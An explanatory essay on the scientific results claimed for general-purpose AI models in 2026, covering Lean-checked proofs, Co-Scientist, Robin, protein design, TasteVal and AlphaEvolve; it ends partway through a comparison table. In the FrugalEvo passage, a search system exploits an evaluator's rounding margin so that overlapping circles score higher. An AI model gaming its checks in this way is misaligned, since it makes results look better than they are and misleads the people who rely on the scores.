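OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a Lean version, on October 6. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). The proof was one of more than 700 papers released together. None lists a human author, which makes it hard to tell how much the company's mathematicians guided the work. Most of the papers were hard to read even for experts, according to theHigherGeometer (2026) on the social network Mathstodon, who also mentions that Fortnow asked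 Claude for a better-written version of the Unique Games proof and got one.

### An exotic sphere

The surface of a ball is a two-dimensional sphere, because it takes two coordinates to give a position on it. Mathematicians also study a four-dimensional version. The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture was the claim that any smooth space that can be matched point by point with this sphere, without tearing, can also be matched with it smoothly.

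GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference between the two kinds of matching with the function *y* = *x*³, which pairs every number with exactly one number. The pairing has no jumps in either direction, but its reverse, the cube root, is infinitely steep at zero, so it isn't smooth there. One matching that isn't smooth proves little, because another might be smooth. To disprove the conjecture, someone had to find a space for which every matching with the ordinary sphere fails to be smooth.

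An internal OpenAI model found such a space, known as an exotic sphere, and OpenAI published the result in six papers dated December 4, 2026. The model used a quantity that must be the same for any two spaces with a smooth matching, and showed that it differs between the new space and the ordinary sphere. This rules out every smooth matching between them without testing each one, which nobody could do. Lean accepted the proof for one exotic sphere, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also argue that there are infinitely many exotic spheres, but the Lean proof doesn't cover that.

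OpenAI has not named the model. *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) credits all six papers only to "OpenAI", so the amount of human guidance is again unclear. An internal model might also have had much more training in mathematics than the models OpenAI sells. The proof by GPT-5.6 Sol is less famous but is better evidence about general-purpose models, because people also use that model for unrelated work.

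### Why proof checkers help so much

Anthropic points out that mathematicians can take years to evaluate a new result without a proof checker. Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that the proof checker Lean is a much stricter test than asking another language model whether an argument looks right. Taylor (2026) writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* that recent AI has made it possible for mathematicians to check their own papers with Lean.

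A checker stops mistakes from accumulating. In Jones's example, a system that gets 98 percent of its steps right will usually make a mistake somewhere in a 50-step project. If a checker rejected each wrong step immediately, the system could try that step again, and would finish after about 51 attempts on average. Even a system that was right only half the time would need about 100 attempts. Without a checker, its chance of getting all 50 steps right would be about one in a quadrillion. (Real proofs are harder than this, because a step can be valid and still lead nowhere.)

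The same signal is useful in training, as it was for AlphaProof, and DeepMind's AlphaEvolve similarly relies on automatic tests. But general-purpose models don't need a checker for every proof. The models that won gold in 2025 wrote ordinary prose for people to grade. Unchecked proofs are riskier, however. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that three of OpenAI's October papers, none of which had a Lean version, have since been retracted because of a sign error.

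Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but people still have to check that it proves the intended statement. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is 3 or more. Xena gives a two-line version in Lean that looks correct but is false, because it allows all the numbers to be zero. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main result.

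Some statements are much harder to check than this. Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, but stating the Hodge conjecture in Lean takes more than 10,000 lines on top of the library. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) think AI has become "remarkably good at proving theorems" but worry that a rush to translate all of mathematics into Lean could do lasting damage.

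Critics of general AI can fairly point out that the most convincing proofs of 2026 depended on Lean, a specialized proof checker that isn't an AI system, and on a library that people spent years building. But the models came up with the proofs, and they were what was new, since mathematicians had already had Lean for years without proving the Riemann hypothesis.

### How far the evidence reaches

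These results refute the claim that general-purpose models can't make major discoveries. The strongest objection is that the models only rearrange what people have already written, but that is hard to reconcile with Moshkovitz's remark about a new construction. The models do build on human work, as human mathematicians do. The mathematician Tim Gowers observed that OpenAI's model used some difficult human mathematics to settle the unit distance conjecture, but he also thought that no human should get credit for the solution.

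Few people expected such fast progress. Shortly before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the forecasting site Metaculus predicted a solution around 2035. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that expert forecasters had given a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of the year.

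The Riemann hypothesis also partly reduces the worry about selection. A company that tries thousands of problems and publishes its successes may have found only the easy ones. Yudkowsky points out that people had named this problem for decades beforehand as a sign of very advanced AI. The models were therefore not just finding famous problems that happened to be easy for them. But mathematics as a whole is a favorable case for AI, as protein structure was for AlphaFold.

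If AI does best where feedback is fast, as Mukunda holds, we should expect it to succeed in mathematics, so these proofs can't count against that view. They also fit the gap that Kapoor and colleagues see between verifiable and open-ended tasks. Suppose each attempt in the 50-step example were a three-month laboratory experiment, and the experiments had to be done one after another. A system that was right half the time would need about 100 experiments, which would take 25 years. Even a system that made no mistakes would need 50 experiments, which would take more than 12 years.

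Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". That could include much of engineering and AI research, and perhaps experiments with fast, clear results. But Williams raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The proofs alone aren't enough to determine which is closer to the truth.

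The results are also a bigger problem for some critics than for others. In mathematics, von Wendt's plan to build only narrow systems would now mean giving up the more successful kind. Aguirre would allow some capable general tools, and a chatbot that answers a mathematician's question is close to what he has in mind. Alpöge's work with Claude may also be close, depending on how much Claude did without supervision. The clearest success for autonomous agents came in September, when OpenAI solved a Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Kakaes reports that 10,000 agents found the solution under the direction of the company's mathematicians.

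Practical benefits may take a long time. Mathematicians had assumed the Riemann hypothesis for decades and had worked out its consequences in hundreds of papers and books, so engineers willing to take the risk could already rely on those consequences. Computer scientists mainly learn from the Unique Games proof which methods not to look for. The Navier–Stokes result shows that an idealized fluid can do something no real fluid does, and Quanta Magazine considers the result important because it is so surprising.

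The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis may not be as useful as it sounds, because a method can beat exponential growth and still be too slow. For example, 2 to the power *n* ÷ log₂ *n* grows more slowly than any exponential. If a method took that many steps for *n* guests, a computer that did a billion billion steps a second would still need about 50,000 years for 1,000 guests. Existing programs already solve many practical cases of 3-SAT quickly, because those cases are much easier than the worst ones.

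New methods in the proofs could be more valuable than the conclusions. A theorem about remainders that Leonhard Euler published in 1763 became part of a widely used encryption system in 1977. But people or other models will have to extract the methods first. Williams writes that the Riemann proof is still too long and rough for anyone to say whether it contains ideas that would help elsewhere.

### Proving a conjecture and posing one

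People posed all four of these problems, and the models answered them. Posing a good problem is a different skill from answering one. Riemann, for example, couldn't prove his hypothesis, but it has guided research for more than 160 years.

A proof checker is little help in judging whether a conjecture is good. Lean can confirm both that 1,000,003 + 2 = 1,000,005 and that the proof of a great theorem is correct, but it can't measure which result is more interesting. A model could propose millions of true statements that nobody would want to use. The usual evidence that a conjecture is good is that mathematicians find it fruitful, which can take decades.

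The two skills overlap somewhat. A long proof contains many smaller statements that somebody had to think of before anyone could prove them, and according to Alpöge, Claude came up with some of the most surprising ones. Claude has also found a result that nobody had asked for. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that a failed attempt at the Riemann hypothesis had produced a new partial result about the Riemann zeta function. Claude offered to write it up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. It evidently recognized that the result might be valuable, but a person had chosen the subject.

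## What general-purpose models have found in the laboratory sciences

Laboratory scientists have no equivalent of Lean. If a model proposes that a drug will kill leukemia cells, someone has to grow the cells, add the drug and see what happens. Since 2025 several groups have tested ideas from general-purpose models this way. Some of the ideas were right, but it is often hard to tell how much the model contributed.

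### Google's Co-Scientist

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that proposes research hypotheses. A scientist types in a goal, and several copies of Gemini with different instructions divide the work. One proposes hypotheses, another criticizes them using web searches, a third compares them in pairs and picks winners, and a fourth rewrites the best ones. Each hypothesis gets an Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players, based on its wins and losses, and the cycle repeats.

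Co-Scientist's ratings rose as it ran for longer, but the judge is also a language model, so the higher ratings might reflect more persuasive writing instead of better science. On 11 problems, human experts ranked the outputs of Co-Scientist and three other models from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but its advantage was tiny, since four equally good systems would each average 2.5. The laboratory tests are better evidence than these ratings and rankings.

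In the first test, Co-Scientist searched a list of 2,300 approved drugs for ones that might treat acute myeloid leukemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Oncologists picked five of its 30 top-ranked candidates to test on leukemia cells in a dish, and three worked. The most potent, binimetinib, had already had limited success in a trial in patients whose leukemia had resisted other treatment. Co-Scientist suggested giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead.

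The team then asked for candidates with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukemia. Experts chose three, and one of them, KIRA6, worked. It halved growth in one type of leukemia cell at a concentration of 10 nanomolar, compared with 180 nanomolar in noncancerous control cells, which is a promising gap. But halving growth in two of the other three leukemia types took 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, about five and ten times the concentration for the control cells. A dose high enough to treat those leukemias might do more harm to healthy cells.

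In the second test, researchers asked which of the chemical controls that switch genes on and off would make good drug targets for liver fibrosis, the scarring that follows long-term liver damage. Experts selected three top-ranked suggestions and tested drugs against them on organoids, tiny pieces of liver tissue grown in the laboratory. Drugs against two of the three targets reduced scarring without poisoning the cells. One of these drugs, vorinostat, is already approved to treat one type of cancer, which would make it easier to try in patients.

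The third test was the closest to a blind one. Phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, have a shell that holds their DNA and a tail that attaches to particular kinds of bacteria. Some stretches of bacterial DNA can build their own shells and travel between cells, sometimes carrying genes for antibiotic resistance. Researchers at Imperial College London had discovered how the same stretches reached so many species, but had not yet published the answer when they put the question to Co-Scientist. Two days later, its top-ranked hypothesis was that the shells attach to the tails of many different phages, which was correct.

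Co-Scientist couldn't have copied the answer, which was unpublished, but it had a 2023 paper from the same research group to build on. That paper had reported that these stretches of DNA take tails from phages to spread. The remaining step was to see that they use tails from different phages to enter different species. In its two days, Co-Scientist also only proposed the mechanism, whereas the researchers had to demonstrate it.

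### Robin

FutureHouse, a research organization in San Francisco, built a system that also analyzes experimental results. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes its application to dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness.

Robin started with only the name of the disease. It reviewed 151 papers, proposed ten possible mechanisms, and chose to pursue one involving cells at the back of the eye, which normally swallow waste from the light-sensing cells but do so less well in people with the disease. Robin then reviewed about 400 more papers and suggested 30 existing drugs that might help. The researchers tested the five highest-ranked candidates, and Robin's analysis program examined the data. One candidate, Y-27632, made the cells swallow more waste.

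Robin recommended measuring which genes the drug affected. A gene that helps cells pump out fats was three times as active as usual, which may be relevant because the disease involves fatty deposits. Robin also proposed more drugs. The researchers tried ten, and the best was ripasudil, which works the same way as Y-27632 and which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

People carried out all the experiments and changed one of them. Robin had suggested feeding the cells fragments of real light-sensing cells, but the researchers used fluorescent beads because they had them available. Swallowing beads is a slightly different task from clearing natural waste. The analysis program also needed careful instructions from experts in the relevant methods to produce reliable results.

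According to Robin's analysis, ripasudil increased the swallowing of beads to 7.5 times the normal level. A human analysis of the experiment put the figure at 1.75 times. A discrepancy this large makes it hard to trust the size of any effect Robin reports unless a person has checked it.

The idea was also partly in print, since one of the papers Robin found had already shown that Y-27632 helps weak cells of this type to swallow more. FutureHouse says Robin was the first to propose such drugs for the dry form of the disease on these grounds. It's a sensible connection that people had apparently missed, and because ripasudil is an approved eye drug, its safety is partly known. But Ghareeb and colleagues write that they identified "a novel treatment", when they had a drug that affected cells in a dish. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) warns that, with both Robin and Co-Scientist,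 people can mistake a hypothesis that is ready to test for a broader discovery.

### OpenAI's protein designs

In November 2026, OpenAI reported tests of small proteins that its general-purpose GPT-6 models had helped design. Each protein was meant to bind to a chosen target, as many drugs do. GPT-6.2 received the three-dimensional structures of five targets and used reasoning and ordinary code to design shapes that should fit them. Specialized models then supplied amino acid sequences for those shapes and chose which candidates to test. A protein company, Onava, made 322 of the designs, and 35 (10.9 percent) bound to their targets.

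The successes were spread unevenly across the targets. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that 18 of the 35 were for a single target and that another target had only one. 凤凰網's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a Chinese report, compares the overall success rate with the 19 percent in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized system for designing protein shapes. The comparison is reasonable in one respect, since RFdiffusion's developers also used separate models for the sequences and the screening, but the two sets of targets only partly overlapped.

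The 10.9 percent success rate is hard to interpret because specialized models contributed to it. If 2 percent of GPT-6.2's designs would have bound, and screening discarded 80 percent of all designs without losing any of those, the laboratory would have seen a success rate of 10 percent. A worse screening method would have lowered that rate even if GPT-6.2's designs were the same. A fairer test would put shapes from GPT-6.2 and RFdiffusion through identical screening and try equal numbers of designs from each on the same targets.

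A second experiment had much higher success rates. The models redesigned the parts of six small antibodies that touch the target, and 70 percent of the 182 new versions bound to it. This is an easier problem, because the original antibodies already bound to the target and the models only had to preserve that ability.

In computer tests of building a protein around a required feature, OpenAI's best internal model met the criteria 43.7 percent of the time, compared with 27.8 percent for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than RFdiffusion. OpenAI acknowledges that its models may have memorized some of the answers, and that they are weak at predicting a whole structure from its sequence, which is AlphaFold's task. Although the title of OpenAI's preprint ends with "Beyond Specialized Models", the laboratory results depended on specialized models. RFdiffusion also dates from 2023, and UW Medicine's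 *Researchers achieve major advance in protein design* (2026) announces a newer specialized model that outperforms its predecessors on difficult designs, so the specialized models that OpenAI's must match are still improving.

Even so, it is remarkable that a model people also use to write emails can design a protein that binds at all. Nielsen's forecast that general models would gradually catch up with special-purpose ones looks more likely to be right than it did in 2023.

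### How credit goes wrong

The best-documented case of wrongly crediting a model with a discovery comes from mathematics. Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website that lists which ones are solved. In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke posted that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems "listed as open". According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted the post. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems, which Bloom had marked as open because he didn't know about those papers.

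Olson wrote in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (2025) that the model had merely scraped answers off the internet and repeated them. This slightly understates what the model did. Finding an obscure paper and recognizing that it answers a question is useful, especially when the person who maintains the list of problems has missed it, though it is not the same as solving the problem.

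The same mistake happened two months later. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, announced on Christmas morning that AI had solved Problem 333. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled it in a 1977 paper. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind used Gemini to go through 700 problems listed as open. The team reported new solutions to four and found old, forgotten solutions to nine more. Without searching the literature, it might have claimed all 13 as discoveries. Genuine solutions soon became common, so the early mistakes were poor evidence of what AI could do a few months later.

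Mathematicians could correct these claims of novelty quickly because a single old proof is enough to refute one. In biology, earlier work usually contains only part of the idea, as it did with binimetinib, the phage tails and Y-27632. Whether the rest counts as a discovery is a matter of degree, and a biologist who wants to dispute the claim has to read much more than one paper.

Human selection also makes results harder to judge. Suppose 6 of Co-Scientist's 30 leukemia candidates would have worked. Picking five at random would yield one success on average, so if oncologists picked five and got three, much of the credit would belong to the oncologists. DeepMind made a later result on Erdős problems easier to judge by reporting that its agent had solved 9 of the 353 it tried.

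The leukemia tests also lacked a useful comparison. Four of the eight single drugs worked, but Co-Scientist had suggested all eight, and many drugs can kill cancer cells in a dish. The researchers could have also tested drugs that oncologists had chosen without AI and drugs chosen at random, without telling the laboratory which were which. If half of those drugs had worked too, Co-Scientist would have contributed very little.

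Companies also announce results before anyone else can check them. In January 2025 OpenAI said its model GPT-4b micro had improved two proteins that turn ordinary cells into stem cells, by up to 50 times on some measures. The Decoder pointed out that outside scientists couldn't verify this until OpenAI and its partner, Retro Biosciences, published their research, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had invested $180 million in Retro. Even a confirmed result would be weak evidence about general-purpose models, because GPT-4b micro specialized in proteins. Google's C2S-Scale is also specialized, as a language model with extra training on data from cells. Claude's discovery of a possible new gene-editing machine, which Anthropic announced in September 2026, may be more important than anything from Co-Scientist or Robin, but that depends on whether other laboratories can get it to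 edit genes reliably.

### Choosing which experiments to run

In most of these cases, a model proposed an answer. A good scientist also has to decide what to try next and what to conclude from a disappointing result. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured these skills in AI research, where experiments run on a computer.

The study set eight open-ended problems, such as choosing training data or modeling what people prefer. Participants described each experiment in words, and a separate AI model, always the same one, wrote the code, ran it and reported the result. Each participant had 40 hours on a single processor. At least two human experts attempted each problem, and the best of their attempts became the standard. A participant's score was the processor time that attempt took divided by the time the participant needed to do equally well, so matching an expert's 40-hour result in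 20 hours would score 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A typical run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The result is evidence of good judgment about experiments, which many people had expected to remain a human strength for longer. The human experts used the same coding model, so Claude's advantage can't have come from writing better code. It also didn't come directly from thinking faster, because only the experiments counted against the 40 hours.

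A score like this could affect how long research takes. If a cure would otherwise take 60 years of successive experiments, needing 2.3 times fewer of them would cut that to about 26 years. Nobody has shown that the advantage carries over to biology, and there are reasons to expect a smaller one there. Scoring an attempt in TasteVal usually took less than ten minutes, and participants always knew how well they were doing. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, did about half as well, though four problems are too few to measure the drop precisely.

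The models were also worse than the experts at deciding whether a result meant anything. The strongest human participants measured how much results varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. This weakness would be more serious in a biology laboratory, where results tend to be noisier and repeating an experiment takes weeks.

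Jaffe and Sherburn examined 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a truly new component. The human experts' submissions had none either, so the result doesn't prove that AI can only recombine existing ideas. Forty hours on one processor is probably too little time and computing power for anyone to invent much.

TasteVal gave everyone the problem to solve, so it didn't measure whether a model can choose a good one. Other tests suggest that choosing problems is harder for AI. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, November 2026) compared models with a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than those he had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-generated research proposals with the papers that researchers in four areas of computer science went on to write. The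 models were fairly good at finding the general directions that researchers were pursuing, but much worse at turning them into the specific approaches that researchers chose.

A problem with these tests is that their questions have no agreed right answer. IdeaTaste scores a model higher for resembling human researchers, so a brilliant proposal that nobody else thought of would lower its score. Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and estimated that human researchers would agree with the test's answers only 77 percent of the time. AI seems to be worse at choosing questions than at choosing experiments, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that Claude chooses experiments well.

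### Compared with AlphaFold

AlphaFold's results are far better confirmed than those from Co-Scientist, Robin and OpenAI. AlphaFold passed a blind test on dozens of proteins, other groups rebuilt it, and laboratories have since compared its predictions with their own data. Co-Scientist had a similar test on gene transfer, but it covered only one question, and part of the answer had already been published. The evidence for ripasudil, the drug Robin proposed, comes mostly from one organization's experiments on cells, and OpenAI's binding results come from one company working with OpenAI.

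AlphaFold is also more important so far. It has measurably increased research on neglected proteins, whereas nobody has shown that Co-Scientist or Robin has changed what a whole field studies. None of their drug candidates has helped a patient with the disease it was newly proposed for. The comparison is a little unfair because AlphaFold has had about five years to spread and these systems have had less than two. But AlphaFold was already impressive when the assessors announced its scores. The first cell experiments could not have shown that Co-Scientist had found a comparably good leukemia drug, because most drugs that work in a dish fail in people.

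General-purpose models can help with a much wider range of problems than specialized ones. Gemini produced useful ideas about leukemia, liver scarring and bacterial genes. AlphaFold could not have proposed any of them, and building a specialized system for each problem would have made little sense when the researchers needed only a few good suggestions. This supports the developers' claim that general systems can help with the many small decisions that follow a discovery like AlphaFold's.

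The laboratory evidence gives less support to the case for autonomy. Experts chose which of Co-Scientist's ideas to test, and people ran every experiment for Robin. Aguirre could accept nearly all of this as the work of general tools under human control. TasteVal fits his view less well, because Claude chose one experiment after another without a scientist's approval and did better than the experts. But a person could have read each proposal before it ran, often with little delay, because the experiments took hours.

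## Systems that are partly specialized and partly general

Many of the most useful scientific AI systems of 2026 have both general and specialized parts, so it isn't obvious whether their successes are evidence for general or specialized AI. OpenAI's GPT-6 models, for example, relied on specialized models to finish their protein designs, and AlphaProof relied on Lean. Researchers can test how much the general-purpose part contributes by removing it, or replacing it with a human expert, and seeing how much worse the results get. They have already run rough versions of this test on some systems.

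### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs. One problem it worked on was to fit 26 circles of any size into a square with sides of length 1, so that their radii add up to as much as possible. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a process that would go like this for the circles:

1. A person writes an evaluator, a program that checks that the circles fit without overlapping and adds up their radii. The person also supplies a simple starting program.
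2. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier program to improve and a few others for inspiration, and puts them in a prompt with their scores.
3. Gemini suggests changes to the code.
4. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
5. AlphaEvolve adds the program to a database, which favors high scores but keeps some variety, and goes back to step 2.

The variety is useful because a program with a mediocre score may contain an idea that works well in another program. Gemini's bad suggestions do little harm, because they get low scores. But AlphaEvolve can't work on problems where someone has to test each idea by hand, which excludes most laboratory science.

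For many of the mathematical problems, Gemini, a general-purpose model, wrote very specialized programs to search for the answer instead of looking for it directly. Each program had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best answer found so far.

The team tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems. It matched the best known result on about 75 percent of them and beat it on about 20 percent. Many of the matched results probably can't be improved. The gains were often small. For example, the sum of the circles' radii rose from 2.634 to 2.6358, an increase of less than a tenth of a percent. Even so, the physicist Mario Krenn, quoted in Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*, thought AlphaEvolve was the "first successful demonstration of new discoveries based on general-purpose LLMs".

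AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (grids of numbers) that takes 48 multiplications and works for complex numbers. The usual method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice handles the 4 × 4 case with 49. AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system that specialized in matrix multiplication, had reached 47, but only in binary arithmetic (Google DeepMind, 2025). This is some evidence that a system built around a general-purpose model can beat a specialized one at its own task, though AlphaEvolve was also about three years newer.

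### Taking AlphaEvolve apart

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on two problems, removing one part at a time. The results got worse when they used only a small language model or made Gemini start from the same program every time.

Other researchers found that much simpler systems can do nearly as well. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) asked a newer version of Gemini for a batch of programs, showed it a random selection of the ones that ran, and asked for more. With a budget of $20 per problem, this method matched or beat AlphaEvolve's results on four of nine problems. It did far worse on another, finding how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve had found an arrangement of 593, one more than the previous record, while the simple method reached only 438.

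Reformulating a problem sometimes helped more than changing the search method. On one problem, AlphaEvolve had lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions, and every method they tried then reached 0.3482. This human reformulation lowered the bound by about 20 times as much as AlphaEvolve had.

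A stricter test uses no language model. In *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems*, Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026) described packing problems as equations and inequalities and gave them to standard optimization software. They set many new records, and in earlier work they had improved on some of AlphaEvolve's results. The circle problem needed only textbook definitions, but packing circles into an ellipse took expertise. For problems like these, an expert with the right software can evidently replace the language model with little or no loss of quality.

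The optimization software works only on problems that someone can write as equations, whereas AlphaEvolve needs only a program and a way to score it. Google has also used AlphaEvolve to redesign part of a chip and to speed up the training of Gemini, so its main advantage over the optimization software is that it works on a wider range of problems.

It is also unclear how inventive such systems are. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. The systems most often adjusted numbers in an existing program. About 30 percent of the lines of code they added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. Changes to a program's structure were less common but more likely to help.

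The evaluator can also reward the wrong thing. *FrugalEvo* (2026) presents a cheaper successor that raised the sum of the radii to 2.635996 for $1.68. One of its steps enlarged the circles slightly, within the evaluator's margin for rounding errors, so part of the tiny gain over AlphaEvolve may come from overlaps too small for the evaluator to count. Berthold and colleagues allowed no such margin in their checks.

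People therefore have to choose the evaluator carefully. Google DeepMind set up most of its mathematical experiments within hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would lead it to valid solutions. The difference may be that mathematicians usually know exactly what they want to maximize, while other scientists often have to work it out as they go.

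### Models trained on one science

A domain foundation model learns from a large amount of data in one field and can do many tasks in that field. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, learned to predict the next letter of DNA in genomes from every major branch of life, much as a language model learns to predict the next word in text.

Evo 2 can help identify harmful mutations without being trained on examples labeled as harmful. Evolution tends to remove harmful mutations, so they are rare in the genomes Evo 2 was trained on, and the model assigns them low probabilities. Suppose it assigns the usual version of a gene 1,000 times the probability of a patient's version, while most harmless mutations change the probability by less than a factor of ten. A doctor would then have a reason to investigate the patient's mutation, but not proof that it causes the disease.

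DeepMind trained AlphaGenome on laboratory measurements of how cells use DNA. According to Kohli, it predicts how a single mutation affects many of the processes that regulate genes. Only about 2 percent of human DNA contains instructions for proteins, so AlphaFold can't help with most mutations. AlphaGenome can help with some of those.

These models are broader than AlphaFold but can't plan a study or discuss physics. *Keep the Future Human* mentions that many designs are possible between totally narrow and fully general systems, and Aguirre could easily accept both models as tools.

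C2S-Scale is harder to classify because it began as a general-purpose language model. Google and Yale University started with Gemma, a family of language models that anyone can download, and trained it further on data from individual cells. They turned each cell into text by listing the names of its genes from most to least active, so the model could learn from cells and from writing about biology in the same way. *Scaling Large Language Models For Next-Generation Single-Cell Analysis* reports that the model's performance improved consistently as it grew to 27 billion parameters.

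The team used C2S-Scale to look for a drug that would make tumors easier for the immune system to find. Cells display fragments of their proteins on their surface, and immune cells use these fragments to recognize cancer. Many tumors display too few, but a signaling protein called interferon makes cells display more. The team therefore wanted a drug that would strengthen a weak interferon signal but do little without one.

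C2S-Scale predicted the effects of more than 4,000 drugs in two settings, one with a weak interferon signal and one without. It predicted that silmitasertib, an experimental cancer drug, would greatly increase the display only in the setting with the signal. The team then tested the drug on a type of human cell that was not in the training data. Google's *How a Gemma model helped discover a new potential cancer therapy pathway* reports that silmitasertib alone had no effect, a low dose of interferon alone had a modest effect, and the two together increased the display by roughly 50 percent.

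The C2S-Scale result is better evidence than Co-Scientist's leukemia results, because the model predicted that the drug would work in one setting and fail in another, which is harder to get right by luck. But the result covers only one drug tested on cells, and we can't tell from one success how often the model's predictions are right.

The result also doesn't show how much C2S-Scale gained from starting as a language model. To find out, someone could train the same network on the cell data alone and compare how well the two models predict the effects of a few dozen drugs. If they did equally well, the result would count as a success for specialized AI. If the language model did much better, what it had learned from ordinary text would have improved its predictions about cells, as we would expect from Nielsen's account of general models.

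### Agents that use specialized models

A general-purpose agent doesn't have to learn to predict protein shapes if it can run a program that already does. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) introduced a product that works this way in June. A scientist describes a task in ordinary language, and a coordinating agent divides it among other agents, which search databases, write code and run specialized models. The models include Evo 2, OpenFold3 and Boltz-2, the successor to the MIT group's Boltz-1. Another agent checks the citations and calculations. Quartz (2026) reports that Claude Science runs on Anthropic's existing models, so all of its specialization comes from the tools and instructions.

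Some early users have saved a lot of time. Stephen Francis, who studies brain tumors at the University of California, San Francisco, says some genetic analyses take about a tenth as long as before, and his group checked the results independently. Jérôme Lecoq, a neuroscientist at the Allen Institute, and his team used to take up to two years to write a long literature review. He now has about ten reviews, though the team is still working with experts to improve the agents that check them. Anthropic chose these examples to promote the product, so they probably aren't typical.

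The most informative test so far was in protein design. In August 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* reported that Claude had designed proteins to bind to 15 targets and succeeded with 14. Adaptyv, a company that tests such designs, made 1,320 of them, and 354 (27 percent) bound. Claude also compared very well with the human designers in contests run by Adaptyv.

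Claude did this by running specialized models. *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* (Horsman, 2026) lists RFdiffusion3, ProteinMPNN and several others that protein designers already use every day. Horsman says the prompt was about 30,000 tokens (perhaps 20,000 words) and explained which tools to use, which scores to trust and what might go wrong.

Claus Wilke, in *Has Anthropic solved the peptide-binder design problem?* (2026), wondered how Claude could beat so many human experts who had the same tools. Two days later, in *Anthropic has not solved the peptide-binder design problem* (2026), he concluded that the tools weren't the same. Claude had been prompted to score its designs with ESMFold2, a specialized model released only a few months earlier. Wilke relied on an analysis by Brandon Frenz, an experienced protein designer who uses ESMFold2 himself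 and considers it faster and more accurate than its competitors.

The comparison with earlier contests therefore can't separate Claude's contribution from ESMFold2's. A better test would give human experts ESMFold2, the same computing budget and the same targets. Anthropic published its prompt and data, so someone could also write a program that follows the same instructions without a language model. If that program did nearly as well, most of the credit would belong to the specialized models and the people who wrote the prompt.

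Claude might still be valuable in that case. Experts had to write the instructions only once, and Claude then applied them to 15 targets, each of which would previously have taken a specialist weeks or months. Horsman thinks the real innovation is that people who aren't protein designers can now direct these tools in ordinary language.

### Five systems compared

The table compares five of these systems by the breadth of their training data and tasks and by their autonomy, and lists a proposed removal test for each. AlphaGenome and Evo 2 have no general-purpose part to remove, so their tests narrow their training instead.

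| System | Training data | Tasks | Autonomy | Removal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGenome | DNA, with measurements of how cells use it | Predicting the effects of DNA changes | Very low: it answers one query at a time | Train a separate model for each kind of measurement |
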